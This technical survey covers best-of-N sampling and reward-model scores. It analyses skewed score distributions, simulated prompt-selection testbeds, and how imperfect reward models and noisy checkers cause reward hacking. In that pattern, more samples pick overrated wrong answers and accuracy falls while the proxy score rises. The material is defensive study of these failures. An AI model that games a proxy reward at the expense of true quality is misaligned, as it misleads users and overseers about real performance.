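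Other measurements show lopsided distributions. Skewness, a measure of asymmetry, is zero for a bell curve and negative when the longer tail is on the low side. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, scored 8,192 answers to each of four requests, which they had picked without looking at the scores. Skewness was negative for all four, from −0.22 to −0.75, and was strongest for a request about topics for motivational stories.

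When scores are negatively skewed, taking the best of several samples raises the score less than it would under a bell curve. For a reversed gamma distribution with a skewness of −0.75 (chosen for convenience, not fitted to the data), the expected best of 32 samples is about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.07 for a bell curve.

Two overlapping groups of answers can also produce this kind of skew. If 80% of answers belong to a group centred two standard deviations above the rest, the combined histogram has a single peak and a skewness of −0.37, well inside the range that Aouad and colleagues measured.

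Skew can affect which selection strategy is worth using. In *AdaBoN*, Raman, Asi and Kale (2026) combined four language models with three reward models and found that the score distributions were mostly smooth, with a few peaks and sometimes some skew. Their adaptive rule splits three quarters of the sampling budget equally among a batch of five questions, then gives the rest to the questions with the largest predicted rise in best score. With the language model Qwen2.5-7B and two of the reward models, the rule beat an equal split of the same budget in 60% and 62% of runs on the median batch. With the third reward model, ArmoRM, it won only 54% of runs, and only 49% on a set of safety-related requests.

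Raman and colleagues traced the drop to left-skewed scores, which they found on the vast majority of questions for this pair of models. When most answers score close to the maximum, a few samples are enough to reach it, so it hardly matters which question gets the extra samples. The invented prompt that usually scored 1 and occasionally −4 was also left-skewed. ArmoRM's scores for the other three language models were not unusually skewed, so the skew depends on the language model as well as the reward model.

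They also tested a simpler rule that allocates the extra samples in proportion to each question's standard deviation. It did no better than an equal split, with median win rates between 48% and 50%. This supports the earlier point that high variance alone doesn't mean extra samples will help.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, fitted only the top fifth of the reward distribution. They took two partial answers to a hard competition problem, each about 100 tokens (short pieces of text), and had a small model complete each one 5,000 times. The bodies of the two histograms were irregular, but the upper tails closely followed a bell curve. The R² of the fit, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.996 and 0.999 for the tails, compared with 0.985 and 0.971 for the whole distributions. Nine more partial answers gave similar results.

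These R² values overstate how well a bell curve fits the scores. They compare the sorted scores with the sorted values a bell curve would produce, and two rising sequences always match fairly well. Even a uniform distribution would have an R² of about 0.955 when computed over the whole distribution.

A search experiment gives stronger evidence that the tail matters. With a budget of 500 completions per problem, Li and colleagues chose which partial answer to continue by either its predicted upper tail or its average score. Over 30 problems, the best scores added up to 91.2 with the tail and 61.5 with the average. The experiment doesn't establish that the tail is exactly a bell curve, because each prediction used about five scores with their settings at this budget.

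### Why the measurements differ, and when it matters

The papers used different reward models and different tasks, such as arithmetic, which has right and wrong answers, and suggesting story topics, which doesn't. They also describe different parts of the score distribution. Aouad and colleagues compared all the scores with a bell curve that had the same mean and variance, and found departures in the tails. Li and colleagues fitted a separate bell curve to the top fifth of scores. A left-skewed distribution can differ from a bell curve overall and still have a top fifth that fits one.

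A bell curve fitted to the mean and variance of the scores can replace the real distribution in some cases, depending on its shape and the number of samples. Suppose the scores form two humps centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If 30% of answers fall in the upper hump, the bell curve gives an expected highest score among 32 answers of about 3.5, which is correct. If only 5% fall there, it gives 0.95, but the true value is 1.98. The error is largest on questions where good answers are rare, which are also the questions where repeated sampling can help most.

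Raman and colleagues tried bell curves and skewed bell curves, but for most pairs of models both did worse than a smoothed version of the observed scores. The theory of Aouad and colleagues also assumes bell-curve rewards. It predicts how the achievable gain grows with the reward model's training data, and that prediction fitted averages over 128 requests well. An inaccurate reward distribution for each request may therefore do little harm to an average over many requests.

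A categorical reward, which is a finite list of values with probabilities, can approximate any of these shapes. The difficulty is choosing the probabilities. One solution is to take them from a real model's answers.

### Recording a real model's answers

Mahmud and colleagues built four recorded environments this way. They had ChatGPT-o3 write the prompts for each task and sampled 128 answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for every pair of prompt and question.

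| Environment | Prompts | Questions | Answers sampled | What the table stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 25 | 316 | 1.0 million | Four most common answers, plus "other" |
| CommonsenseQA | 48 | 1,500 | 9.2 million | One of five options |
| Helpful-Harmless | 20 | 1,355 | 3.5 million | Scores for helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Summarization | 20 | 1,201 | 3.1 million | Scores for preference and faithfulness |

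The next step turns each answer into a category. For MATH, a program extracts the final whole number. For the last two tasks, two public reward models score each answer, and Mahmud and colleagues rescale the scores to the range −1 to 1 and group them in steps of 0.5. Each category's probability is its share of the 128 answers, so a category with 32 answers gets 0.25. When an exploration rule later tries an arm, the simulation picks a question and draws from the stored probabilities instead of calling the language model. The cost of a sample depends on the average length of the prompt's answers, except on CommonsenseQA, where all answers are equally long and cost 0.01.

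Sampling took about 2,000 GPU-hours, or roughly ten days on Mahmud and colleagues' eight-GPU cluster. After that, every experiment runs quickly on an ordinary computer. Running eight exploration rules at six budgets, 200 times each, in four environments uses about 690 million answers for the searches alone. That is 41 times the number recorded, and generating new ones at the same rate would take about 82,000 GPU-hours.

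Recording also removes most of the sampling noise that spoils a small pilot study. Each MATH prompt has 40,448 recorded answers across 316 problems, so noise shifts its average accuracy on those problems by only about 0.2 percentage points. The choice of problems adds more error. If success rates vary between problems with a standard deviation of 0.35, using a different 316 problems would typically shift the average by about 2 points.

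### Rare answers

An answer with true probability p is missing from all 128 samples with probability (1 − p)^128, which is 28% when p is 1% and 53% when p is 0.5%. If the answer is missing, the table gives it a probability of zero, and no exploration rule can draw it, however large its budget.

Errors in a rare answer's recorded probability hardly affect majority voting, because a rare answer almost never wins a vote. They can affect best-of-N a good deal if the rare answer is excellent. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in 27.5% of real batches of 32. In the recorded environment, it appears in no batches if the 128 samples didn't include it, in 22% if they included it once, and in 40% if they included it twice.

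Averaging over hundreds of questions cancels most of these errors but leaves a bias. The average chance of drawing the rare answer in a batch of 32 is 24.8%, about a tenth below the true value. The simulation draws from the same 128 answers with replacement, so a batch of 32 contains only about 28 different ones on average. The shortfall grows with the batch size, and a table built from 128 answers is of little use for estimating the best of 1,000.

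More samples help to catch rare answers, but slowly. For a 95% chance of seeing an answer at least once, each pair of prompt and question needs 299 samples if the answer has a probability of 1%, and 598 if it has a probability of 0.5%. Drawing 598 samples per pair would raise the total compute for the four environments from 2,000 to more than 9,000 GPU-hours.

Smoothing is an easier remedy. Raman and colleagues draw one of the observed scores at random and add Gaussian noise, so their simulated scores can exceed the highest observed score. But the noise also widens the distribution. With 128 scores, the standard rule for setting the noise level increases the standard deviation by about 7%. If the scores were Gaussian, that would overstate the expected best of 32 by about 0.14 standard deviations.

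### Coarse categories

Grouping discards more information, some of which Mahmud and colleagues could have kept. On MATH, the "other" category can contain many different wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.3, three wrong answers have 0.1 each, and the remaining 0.4 is spread over dozens of rare ones. With enough real votes, the correct answer wins, but if the simulation counts "other" as a single answer, "other" wins. This is a milder form of the distortion in Synth-Bernoulli.

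The choice of which four answers to keep could matter more. Mahmud and colleagues keep the most common answers to each problem, counted across all prompts, and they mention no exception for the correct answer in the appendix. If one prompt produces the correct answer to a hard problem 20% of the time and the other 24 never do, correct answers make up less than 1% of the 3,200 answers to that problem. They may well end up in "other", and then the table no longer shows that only this prompt can lead to the correct answer. CommonsenseQA questions have only five options, so that dataset avoids both issues.

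Grouping the reward-model scores in steps of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 leaves about five possible values per objective. Ties are therefore very common in a batch of 32, although tied answers may differ by almost 0.5 in their original scores. Grouping can affect a single question in either direction. The table shows two invented questions whose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, assuming grouping rounds each score to the nearest multiple of 0.5.

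| Centre of the scores | Original: one answer | Original: best of 8 | Rounded: one answer | Rounded: best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Before rounding, sampling eight answers gains 0.14 on both questions. After rounding, the gain is 0.02 on the first question, where nearly all scores round to the same value, and 0.25 on the second, where half of them round up.

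With a single objective, these errors tend to cancel across questions. Taking the highest rounded score gives the same result as rounding the highest score, and rounding moves a number up about as often as down if the scores are spread evenly between the steps. The errors don't cancel at the top of the scale, where every score from 0.75 upwards becomes 1. Once a prompt regularly reaches 0.75, further samples no longer improve the result. The table therefore can't distinguish a prompt whose best answers score 0.8 from one whose best answers score 0.98, though the second would normally do better under best-of-N.

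Rescaling can make this worse. Mahmud and colleagues don't describe their rescaling method in the appendix, but a common one maps the lowest observed score to −1 and the highest to 1. If the scores are left-skewed, a few very bad answers then set the lower end of the scale. For example, if raw scores run from −10 to 5 but nearly all lie between 0 and 5, those scores are rescaled to between 0.33 and 1, and rounding leaves only two values for them.

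Coarse scores are also a poor test of rules that use the spread of the scores. Wan and colleagues' rule draws three answers, then stops as soon as the expected improvement from another sample, estimated from the mean and spread so far, no longer justifies drawing it. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 around one of the rounded values, three answers get identical rounded scores about 49% of the time. The measured spread would then be zero and the rule would stop at once, which it would not do with the original scores. Raman and colleagues warn that their smoothing method may not suit reward models with discrete scores.

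The scores don't need to be grouped to save space. The Helpful-Harmless environment has about 3.5 million answers with two scores each, which fit in about 28 megabytes. A simulation could draw from the 128 original pairs of scores just as quickly. That would remove the ties and the rounding at the top, although the rare answers would still be missing.

### What the table keeps

A recorded environment keeps most of what the synthetic ones were designed to represent. Draws are independent, and each prompt-question pair has its own probabilities, which preserves differences between questions. For the two-objective tasks, the table stores pairs of scores, so it records whether helpful answers tend to be harmless.

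The table also keeps the trade-off between mean and variance, at least where the spread is large compared with the steps of 0.5. Here the trade-off comes from prompts that a language model wrote for the task, and nobody sorted them into steady and variable types beforehand or decided how common each type should be. If a rule that exploits this trade-off does well on the recorded environments, it can't be because a researcher built the trade-off in.

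Other information disappears along with the text:

- The cost of a sample is an average for the whole prompt. If a prompt produces long answers on hard questions and short ones on easy questions, the simulation charges the same for both.
- Methods that reuse part of an answer have nothing to work on. Li and colleagues' search continues promising partial answers, and Faria and Smith's method repeatedly rewrites the end of an answer.
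- Nobody can swap in a better reward model later without the original answers, so it is worth storing the text even if the simulation never reads it.

### Fitting a simulator to logs

A company that already runs a language model can also estimate reward probabilities from its records of past questions, the prompts it used and whether the answers were good. This requires no new sampling, but it works only under conditions that Mahmud and colleagues' design meets automatically, because they tried every prompt on every question.

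The first condition is that the log records whatever influenced the choice of prompt. Suppose prompt A succeeds on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, while prompt B succeeds on 80% and 40%. A is better on both kinds. But if hard questions make up 80% of the questions the company sends to A and 20% of those it sends to B, the logged success rates are 58% for A and 72% for B. Every exploration rule trained in a simulator fitted to those two averages would learn to choose B, the worse prompt. If the log also records how hard each question was, the researcher can estimate separate rates for easy and hard questions and rank the prompts correctly.

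Each prompt must also have received enough questions of each kind. If only 1% of a prompt's 10,000 logged questions were hard, its estimated success rate on hard questions comes from 100 cases and is typically off by about 5 percentage points. If it never received a hard question, any success rate the simulator uses for hard questions is a guess. The probabilities must also have stayed the same over the logged period, which rules out pooling records from before and after a change of model.

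Simulating majority voting or best-of-N requires several answers to the same question, but an ordinary log has only one. Liu's work on two calls per question showed that even a second answer would allow only rough predictions. A simulator built from single answers can therefore be used to choose among prompts at one sample each, but not to choose the number of samples.

A simulator can match the log and still be wrong. In the example with prompts A and B, a simulator that leaves out difficulty reproduces the logged success rates of 58% and 72% exactly. A safer check is to assign prompts at random for a small share of incoming questions, as Yahoo did with news articles for Chapelle and Li's test, and compare the success rates in that share with the simulator's predictions.

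## When the score used to choose is not the score that counts

Synth-Categorical uses the same score to choose an answer and to grade it, so drawing more samples never lowers the expected reward before costs. The recorded environments for Helpful-Harmless and Summarization also use one score for both, because their tables store only reward-model scores.

The reward model gives each answer a proxy score, which stands in for the true score, the quality the user cares about. If the reward model overrates a few bad answers, a larger batch is more likely to contain one of them, and best-of-N will then pick it.

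### A one-percent error

Adding this problem to a testbed takes only a small table of probabilities. The following example is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose half of the answers to a prompt are correct, and the reward model scores each of them 2. Another 49% are wrong and score 0, and the remaining 1% are wrong but score 3.

Best-of-N returns a correct answer when no answer in the batch scores 3 and at least one scores 2. The probability that no answer scores 3 is 0.99^N, and the probability that every answer scores 0 is 0.49^N, so the chance of a correct answer is 0.99^N − 0.49^N. The table compares this prompt with a second one, where each answer has only a 30% chance of being correct but wrong answers always score 0.

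| Samples | First prompt: accuracy | First prompt: average proxy score | Second prompt: accuracy | Second prompt: average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 1.54 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 2.03 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 2.15 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| 32 | 0.72 | 2.28 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 2.63 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The first prompt's accuracy peaks at six samples and falls below its single-shot accuracy at 69 samples, while its proxy score keeps rising. The second prompt is more accurate from eight samples onwards, but its proxy score is lower at every sample count. If extra samples carry no penalty and the limit is 32, an exploration rule that maximizes the proxy perfectly will return the first prompt with 32 samples. A rule that maximizes the proxy less well and stops at the first prompt with six samples would give the user higher accuracy.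 Comparing exploration rules by proxy score alone would therefore rank the less accurate rule higher.

A cost per sample can accidentally protect the user from drawing so many samples that accuracy falls. At 0.02 per sample, the first prompt's proxy score minus cost is highest at seven samples, where its accuracy is still 0.93. The weighted costs in Synth-Categorical range from 0.002 to 0.1, so only some of its users would be protected.

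### The contest between two upper tails

In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) state that best-of-N succeeds on a problem with a right answer when a correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The odds of this depend on how many answers of each kind the batch contains and how far apart the reward model scores them. On one multiple-choice mathematics question, a small model was right 30% of the time. The scores of its right and wrong answers overlapped, and best-of-N accuracy stayed below 80% even with large batches.

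Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, develop this condition into a theory of what happens as N grows. The first step is from one sample to two. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, and w the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. Two samples succeed if both are right, or if one is right and outscores the other, so their chance of success is p² + 2p(1 − p)w. The gain over one sample is p(1 − p)(2w − 1), so a second sample helps exactly when w is above one half.

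With very many samples, only the upper tails matter. If the scores of both kinds of answer are normally distributed, the highest of n scores grows roughly like the mean plus the standard deviation times √(2 log n). The highest score therefore eventually comes from the kind with the larger standard deviation, whatever the means. Combining the first step with this eventual outcome gives four phases.

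| Does a second sample help? | Which tail wins eventually? | Accuracy as samples are added |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct answers | Rises towards 1 |
| No | Correct answers | Falls, then recovers |
| Yes | Incorrect answers | Rises, then falls towards 0 |
| No | Incorrect answers | Falls towards 0 |

Researchers call the third pattern reward hacking because selection exploits the reward model's errors. The one-percent example fits this pattern because only wrong answers ever score 3, even though a right answer outscores a wrong one 98% of the time.

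For bell curves, reward hacking requires correct answers to have the higher mean and incorrect answers the larger spread. Writing μ for means and σ for standard deviations, with c for correct and w for wrong, Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point as

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

The formula for n* comes from setting the approximate highest scores of the two groups equal. Suppose half of the answers are right, and their scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while the scores of wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Then n* = exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. Integrating the exact distributions numerically puts the peak at five samples, with an accuracy of about 0.65. Accuracy is still 0.64 at seven samples, but it drops to 0.56 at 32 and returns to 0.50 at roughly 60. The formula therefore lands near the peak here, although it is derived as an estimate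 of the later point at which wrong answers catch up. It falls short of that point because √(2 log n) overstates the highest of a small number of scores.

The theory also explains why best-of-N can improve very slowly even when it would almost always select a correct answer at large enough N. With a perfect checker, the chance of failure is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. With normally distributed scores, it shrinks only as a power of N, apart from slower-changing factors. If correct and incorrect answers have the same mean score, but the scores of correct answers have a 20% larger standard deviation, the failure rate falls roughly as N^−0.44, so ten times as many samples reduce it by a factor of less than three.

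Yano and colleagues simulated all four combinations of higher or lower mean and larger or smaller spread, with single-shot accuracies of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Every combination produced the predicted pattern, and in the reward-hacking case n* was close to the observed peak. The simulations used the same bell curves as the theory, so they check the algebra and approximations, but they can't show how often real reward models behave this way.

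### Ten thousand answers per problem

Yano and colleagues used an existing collection of answers covering 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers per pair. The problems cover school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six reward models scored the answers. To measure the accuracy of best-of-N, they drew N of the 10,000 answers at random, picked the highest-scoring one, and repeated this 1,000 times. They already knew which answers were correct, so they could grade each pick by its correctness rather than its reward score.

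They report the average mean and variance of scores for each reward model on three combinations of dataset and language model. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18 cases, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. For individual problems, correct answers had the higher mean 89% of the time. Incorrect answers also had the larger variance 71% of the time, which implies reward hacking under the bell-curve theory.

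Putting some of the averages into the formula gives very different turning points. The answers in this table come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Dataset and reward model | Gap in means | Standard deviation, correct | Standard deviation, incorrect | n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, RAMO | 1.1 | 1.41 | 2.07 | 4 |
| GSM8K, RAMO | 1.2 | 0.70 | 1.18 | 22 |
| GSM8K, Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 3.1 | 1.38 | 2.30 | 280 |
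| MATH, Skywork Qwen3-8B | 3.6 | 2.66 | 3.46 | 25,000 |
| MATH, Skywork Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 7.28 | 8.60 | 1.2 million |

Because the formula is exponential, small errors in its inputs can change the estimate a lot. The published averages for Skywork Qwen3-8B on MATH have about two significant figures, and rounding alone would allow an n* anywhere from about 2,700 to 600,000. The formula also applies to a single problem, whereas these averages summarize a whole dataset. They indicate little more than that the turning point can fall inside or far outside the range of a testbed like Synth-Categorical.

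The 71% figure probably overstates how common reward hacking is. It relies on comparing variances, a shortcut that requires scores to follow a bell curve, though the theory of competing tails does not. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the scores of incorrect answers were left-skewed for all six reward models, so part of their large variance comes from very low scores, which best-of-N discards. A goodness-of-fit test also rejected the bell curve for most problems. For one of the Skywork reward models on MATH, the scores of correct answers passed the test on 41% of problems, and those of incorrect answers passed on 9%.

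Accuracy itself is better evidence. For the four reward models with tabulated results, average accuracy over all problems was still rising at 8,192 samples. With Skywork Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 32.6% at 32 samples to 37.3% at 8,192. In the cases that showed reward hacking, accuracy with the same model fell from 15.8% to 3.7% over that range, with a shallow peak at 256 samples. The other two Skywork models peaked at 256 and 512 samples in such cases, and the fourth reward model was declining by 64. A testbed that stops at 32 samples may therefore miss most of the decline with good reward models, though the averages hide problems where accuracy starts to fall earlier.

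### What early stopping gained

Yano and colleagues turned the formula into a stopping rule that can be used without knowing which answers are right. As answers arrive, the rule fits a mixture of two bell curves to their scores and treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other curve is wider, the rule computes n* and stops once that many answers have arrived. It never stops before 32 answers, because the theory's approximations are unreliable for smaller batches.

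The table gives results with a maximum of 8,192 samples. "Hacking cases" are the ones in which they found reward hacking.

| Reward model | All cases: no stopping | All cases: early stopping | Hacking cases: no stopping | Hacking cases: early stopping | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
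| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 27.9% |
| Allen Institute RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32.0% |

Early stopping hardly changed overall accuracy, so its main benefit was using a fifth to a third fewer samples. In the hacking cases, it recovered only 29% to 44% of the accuracy lost after 32 samples. A rule that reliably detected these cases would have stopped much sooner. With RAMO, a reward model whose scores led to reward hacking particularly often, early stopping also beat ordinary best-of-N in the hacking cases.

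The rule can also stop when it shouldn't. If wrong answers have the higher mean and correct answers the wider spread, accuracy dips before it recovers. The rule then misidentifies the correct answers as the wrong ones and stops during the dip. Only 1.4% of cases had this combination. Requiring the two means to differ by at least 1 would reduce that to 0.4%, but it would also reduce the share of cases where the rule could act from 71% to 57%.

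### Corrupting the top of a score distribution

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) combined real reward-model scores with an invented true score. They used the 1.4-billion-parameter language model Pythia to generate 60,000 answers to one summarization request, then scored them all with a reward model. They set the true score equal to the reward model's score up to a chosen percentile, and made it fall linearly as the reward model's score rose beyond that point. Changing the percentile changes how many of the top-scoring answers have a true score that differs from the reward model's score.

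With this corruption, the true score under best-of-N rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while the proxy score kept rising. Soft best-of-N instead picks each answer in the batch with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The choice is random at λ = 0, and the rule becomes ordinary best-of-N when λ is very large. If three answers score 0, 2 and 3 and λ is 1, the rule picks them with probabilities of about 0.04, 0.26 and 0.71. Even with only the top 5% of answers corrupted, soft best-of-N with the best λ had a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 samples onwards.

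The comparison favours the soft rule, however, because choosing the best λ required true scores, which could also be used to choose the best N. In the one-percent example with 32 samples, the best λ gives an accuracy of about 0.89, compared with 0.72 for best-of-32, but best-of-6 reaches 0.93. Softening is most useful when the batch size is already fixed.

Khalaf and colleagues recognize that N can be tuned too, and their method, HedgeTune, finds the best setting for either rule from a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. It looks for a single peak, relying on a theorem that for best-of-N and similar rules, the expected true score either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. As printed, the theorem covers any bounded true score, which is too broad. Suppose that in the one-percent example, one answer in 10,000 is correct and scores 4, and the share of wrong answers scoring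 3 shrinks from 1% to 0.99%. Accuracy then rises to 0.93 at six samples, falls to about 0.05 at 460, and climbs back above 0.99 by 50,000, so the curve turns twice. A testbed with several layers of error at the top could therefore cause a tuning method that assumes one peak to fail, although few users would draw enough samples to reach the second turn.

Rakhsha and colleagues propose a different remedy, which combines best-of-N with voting. Their rule repeatedly draws small subsets from the batch with replacement, takes the highest-scoring answer in each, and returns the final answer that wins most often. A single overrated answer can win only the subsets that include it. In the one-percent example, with 32 samples and subsets of six, an answer scoring 3 wins most subsets only if at least four of the 32 answers score 3, which happens about three times in 10,000. The rule would be right more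 than 99.9% of the time, provided all the correct answers match. On real benchmarks, it beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of dataset, language model and reward model. Like majority voting, it needs answers that can be matched.

### Proxies that rank the arms differently

A proxy can also guide the search for the best arm. In *RHOPE* (Shi and Li, 2026), a language model predicts the outcome of every possible trial, and the exploration rule combines these predictions with the true outcomes of the trials it runs. For prompt selection, each trial would be one question answered with one prompt, and the prediction would be a low-compute guess at whether the answer will be right.

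Their simulations have ten arms and ten batches of either 100 or 1,000 trials. They set the correlation between the proxy and true outcomes within each arm to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. For Bernoulli outcomes, if an arm's success probability is p and the correlation is r, the proxy is 1 with probability p + r(1 − p) after a true success and p(1 − r) after a true failure. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.6, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Within each arm, the proxy has the same overall success probability as the true outcome, so it ranks the arms correctly by design.

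In a second design, the true outcomes are still right or wrong, but the proxy is a graded score whose average for each arm comes from a separate random draw. The proxy still tracks the outcome within an arm, but its averages are unrelated to which arm is best, so a rule that picked the arm with the highest average proxy would do no better than chance.

The table gives the simple regret of Shi and Li's rule with batches of 100, as a percentage of that of equal sampling. The standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.4 points. The column without a proxy gives results for the older rule they built theirs on.

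| Proxy averages | No proxy | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the true averages | 74.5 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 57.9 |
| Unrelated to the true averages | 74.7 | 73.2 | 65.0 | 57.3 |

Losing the correct ranking made almost no difference because the rule never compares proxy averages between arms. It uses the proxy only to correct for luck in which trials an arm received. Suppose a prompt gets 70% of its trial questions right, and the proxy averages 0.8 on those questions but 0.6 on all questions. The trial questions were apparently easier than average, so the rule lowers its estimate, for example to 60%. Adding a constant to all of that prompt's proxies would leave the correction unchanged.

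Such a correction requires true outcomes for some trials. A search over prompts can get them if someone checks a sample of answers. Best-of-N in ordinary use has only the proxy score, so an overrated answer reaches the user uncorrected.

The benefit depends heavily on the correlation, r. With k similar arms and little prior knowledge about them, proxies reduce the guaranteed regret by a fraction of about r²(1 − 1/k). With ten arms, that is 32% at a correlation of 0.6 but under 4% at 0.2. To see what real proxies achieve, Shi and Li had four language models predict how 627 cancer cell lines would respond to seven drugs. The average correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.31, so two of their three synthetic settings assumed higher correlations than any of these averages.

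In the drug data, using a simple statistical predictor with an average correlation of 0.16 as the proxy raised relative regret to 54.4%, from 42.6% without a proxy. None of the synthetic designs had shown a clear loss, even at a correlation of 0.2.

These experiments assume the correlation is known. If the rule has to estimate the correction from a pilot sample, a weak proxy may not be worth using. For normally distributed outcomes, using the proxy improves the guarantee only if (m − 2)r² is greater than 1, where m is the number of pilot trials and r is the correlation. That takes at least 28 trials at a correlation of 0.2 and at least five at 0.6.

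### Training with a noisy checker

A checker's errors matter even more in training, where its verdicts change the model that produces the next answers. *Rate or Fate?* models this as a bandit whose arms are recurring lines of reasoning. It defines J as the share of right answers the checker accepts (the true-positive rate) minus the share of wrong answers it accepts (the false-positive rate). A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6.

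Training makes a line of reasoning more likely when its rewards are above average for the group of answers sampled together. In the simplest version, with one right and one wrong line of reasoning, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the checker's verdicts. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is below zero, they take over, and at zero there is no systematic change. The paper's title refers to this result: as long as J is positive, noise affects the rate of learning but not its fate.

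Best-of-N with the same checker stops improving at some point, however many samples it draws. If half of the answers are right and best-of-N picks at random among those the checker accepts, then with J at 0.6, as above, its accuracy levels off at 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. Training in theory reaches 100%, because it keeps applying the same small advantage to a changing model.

The delay can exceed the paper's rule of thumb that halving J roughly doubles the number of training steps. If a checker accepts 25% of wrong answers and rejects 25% of correct ones, J is 0.5. According to the equation, reducing wrong answers from 50% to 10% then takes about 2.4 times as many steps as with a perfect checker, and reducing them to 1% takes about five times as many. The last errors are slow to disappear because the useful signal fades while the noise remains.

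*Rate or Fate?* also tests the bandit model's prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open language model, on Python programming tasks with artificial errors added to the rewards. As predicted, accuracy on held-out tasks improved when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

That is good evidence for the model when errors are random, but real checkers often make the same mistake every time, for example when a set of software tests never covers a certain case. Suppose the right line of reasoning has probability 0.3, a wrong one that the checker always accepts has 0.35, and a wrong one that it always rejects has 0.35. The checker accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones, so J is 0.5 and the simple version predicts success. But the full model implies that training converges on the line of reasoning with the highest starting probability among those that earn full reward,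 which here is the wrong one that the checker accepts. A noisy-checker testbed therefore needs to record not only a pair of error rates but also whether errors are fresh on each try or attached to particular answers.

### Measuring the error first

One objection to these environments is that the modeller determines the result by choosing the error. Khalaf and colleagues made the true score fall at the top of the distribution, and best-of-N did badly there. In the one-percent example, performance declines because a wrong answer has the highest score. Either example is enough to refute the claim that more samples never hurt, but neither gives a reason to expect a decline at six samples rather than 6,000.

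Measuring the error before building the environment would answer the objection. Khalaf and colleagues took a step in this direction with a second experiment. They trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, whose scores served as the truth, and flipped a quarter of the preference labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between people. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 requests. In some runs the true score rose and then fell, though no one had designed the decline. In others, choosing by the proxy lowered the true score from the start, so a random answer was the best choice.

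For best-of-N, the main thing to measure is how often answers are right at each level of the proxy score, especially near the top. With 32 samples, the winner comes from the top 10% of answers 97% of the time and from the top 1% about 28% of the time. A random sample of 1,000 checked answers would include only about ten from the top 1%, too few to tell whether the reward model fails there. A more efficient method is to score 10,000 answers with the reward model, which takes little compute, and then check the 100 with the highest scores. This would estimate their accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. Further checks at lower score levels would measure accuracy across the rest of the range.

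The environment can then store a proxy score and a true score for each answer, just as Synth-Categorical stores two objectives. The aggregation rule uses only the proxy score to choose an answer, and the testbed grades that choice by the true score. Mahmud and colleagues' MATH environment would be a natural place to start, because the right answers are known and only the reward-model scores are missing.

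The error curve has to be measured separately for each prompt. In the one-percent example, the two prompts differ mainly in how often the reward model gives their wrong answers high scores, and a curve averaged over both would not show this reason to prefer the second. Yano and colleagues varied the problem and the language model but not the prompt, so their data don't show how much real prompts differ in this respect. Checking 100 top answers for each of 32 prompts would take 3,200 checks, which is quick with an answer key. For summaries and letters, people or a stronger reward model must do the checking, and the measured error is then only the disagreement with those judges.

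## Whether results carry over to language-model benchmarks

A result from a synthetic environment can carry over to a language-model benchmark at three strengths:

- The same failure appears: a rule that breaks down in the simulation also breaks down on the benchmark, for the same reason.
- The same rule wins: if one rule beats another in the simulation, it also beats it on the benchmark.
- The gain is the same size: the winner's lead is about as large on the benchmark as in the simulation.

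In Chapelle and Li's news test, slow feedback hurt UCB as it had in simulation, but the size of the gain did not carry over. Someone checking whether a shortcut is risky needs only the failure to appear in both settings. Someone choosing between two rules needs the same rule to win in both, and someone deciding whether a better arm is worth 37,000 more answers also needs the size of the gain to carry over.

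Three studies ran the same rules on invented probabilities and on real models' answers.

### Six environments, one set of rules

Mahmud and colleagues report that full PSST, their elimination rule, had the best final performance in four of the six environments. Screening prompts with single answers first usually found a good arm sooner. At small budgets, screening matched or beat full PSST on three of the four recorded environments. But keeping very few prompts after the screen performed poorly on both synthetic environments and on Summarization.

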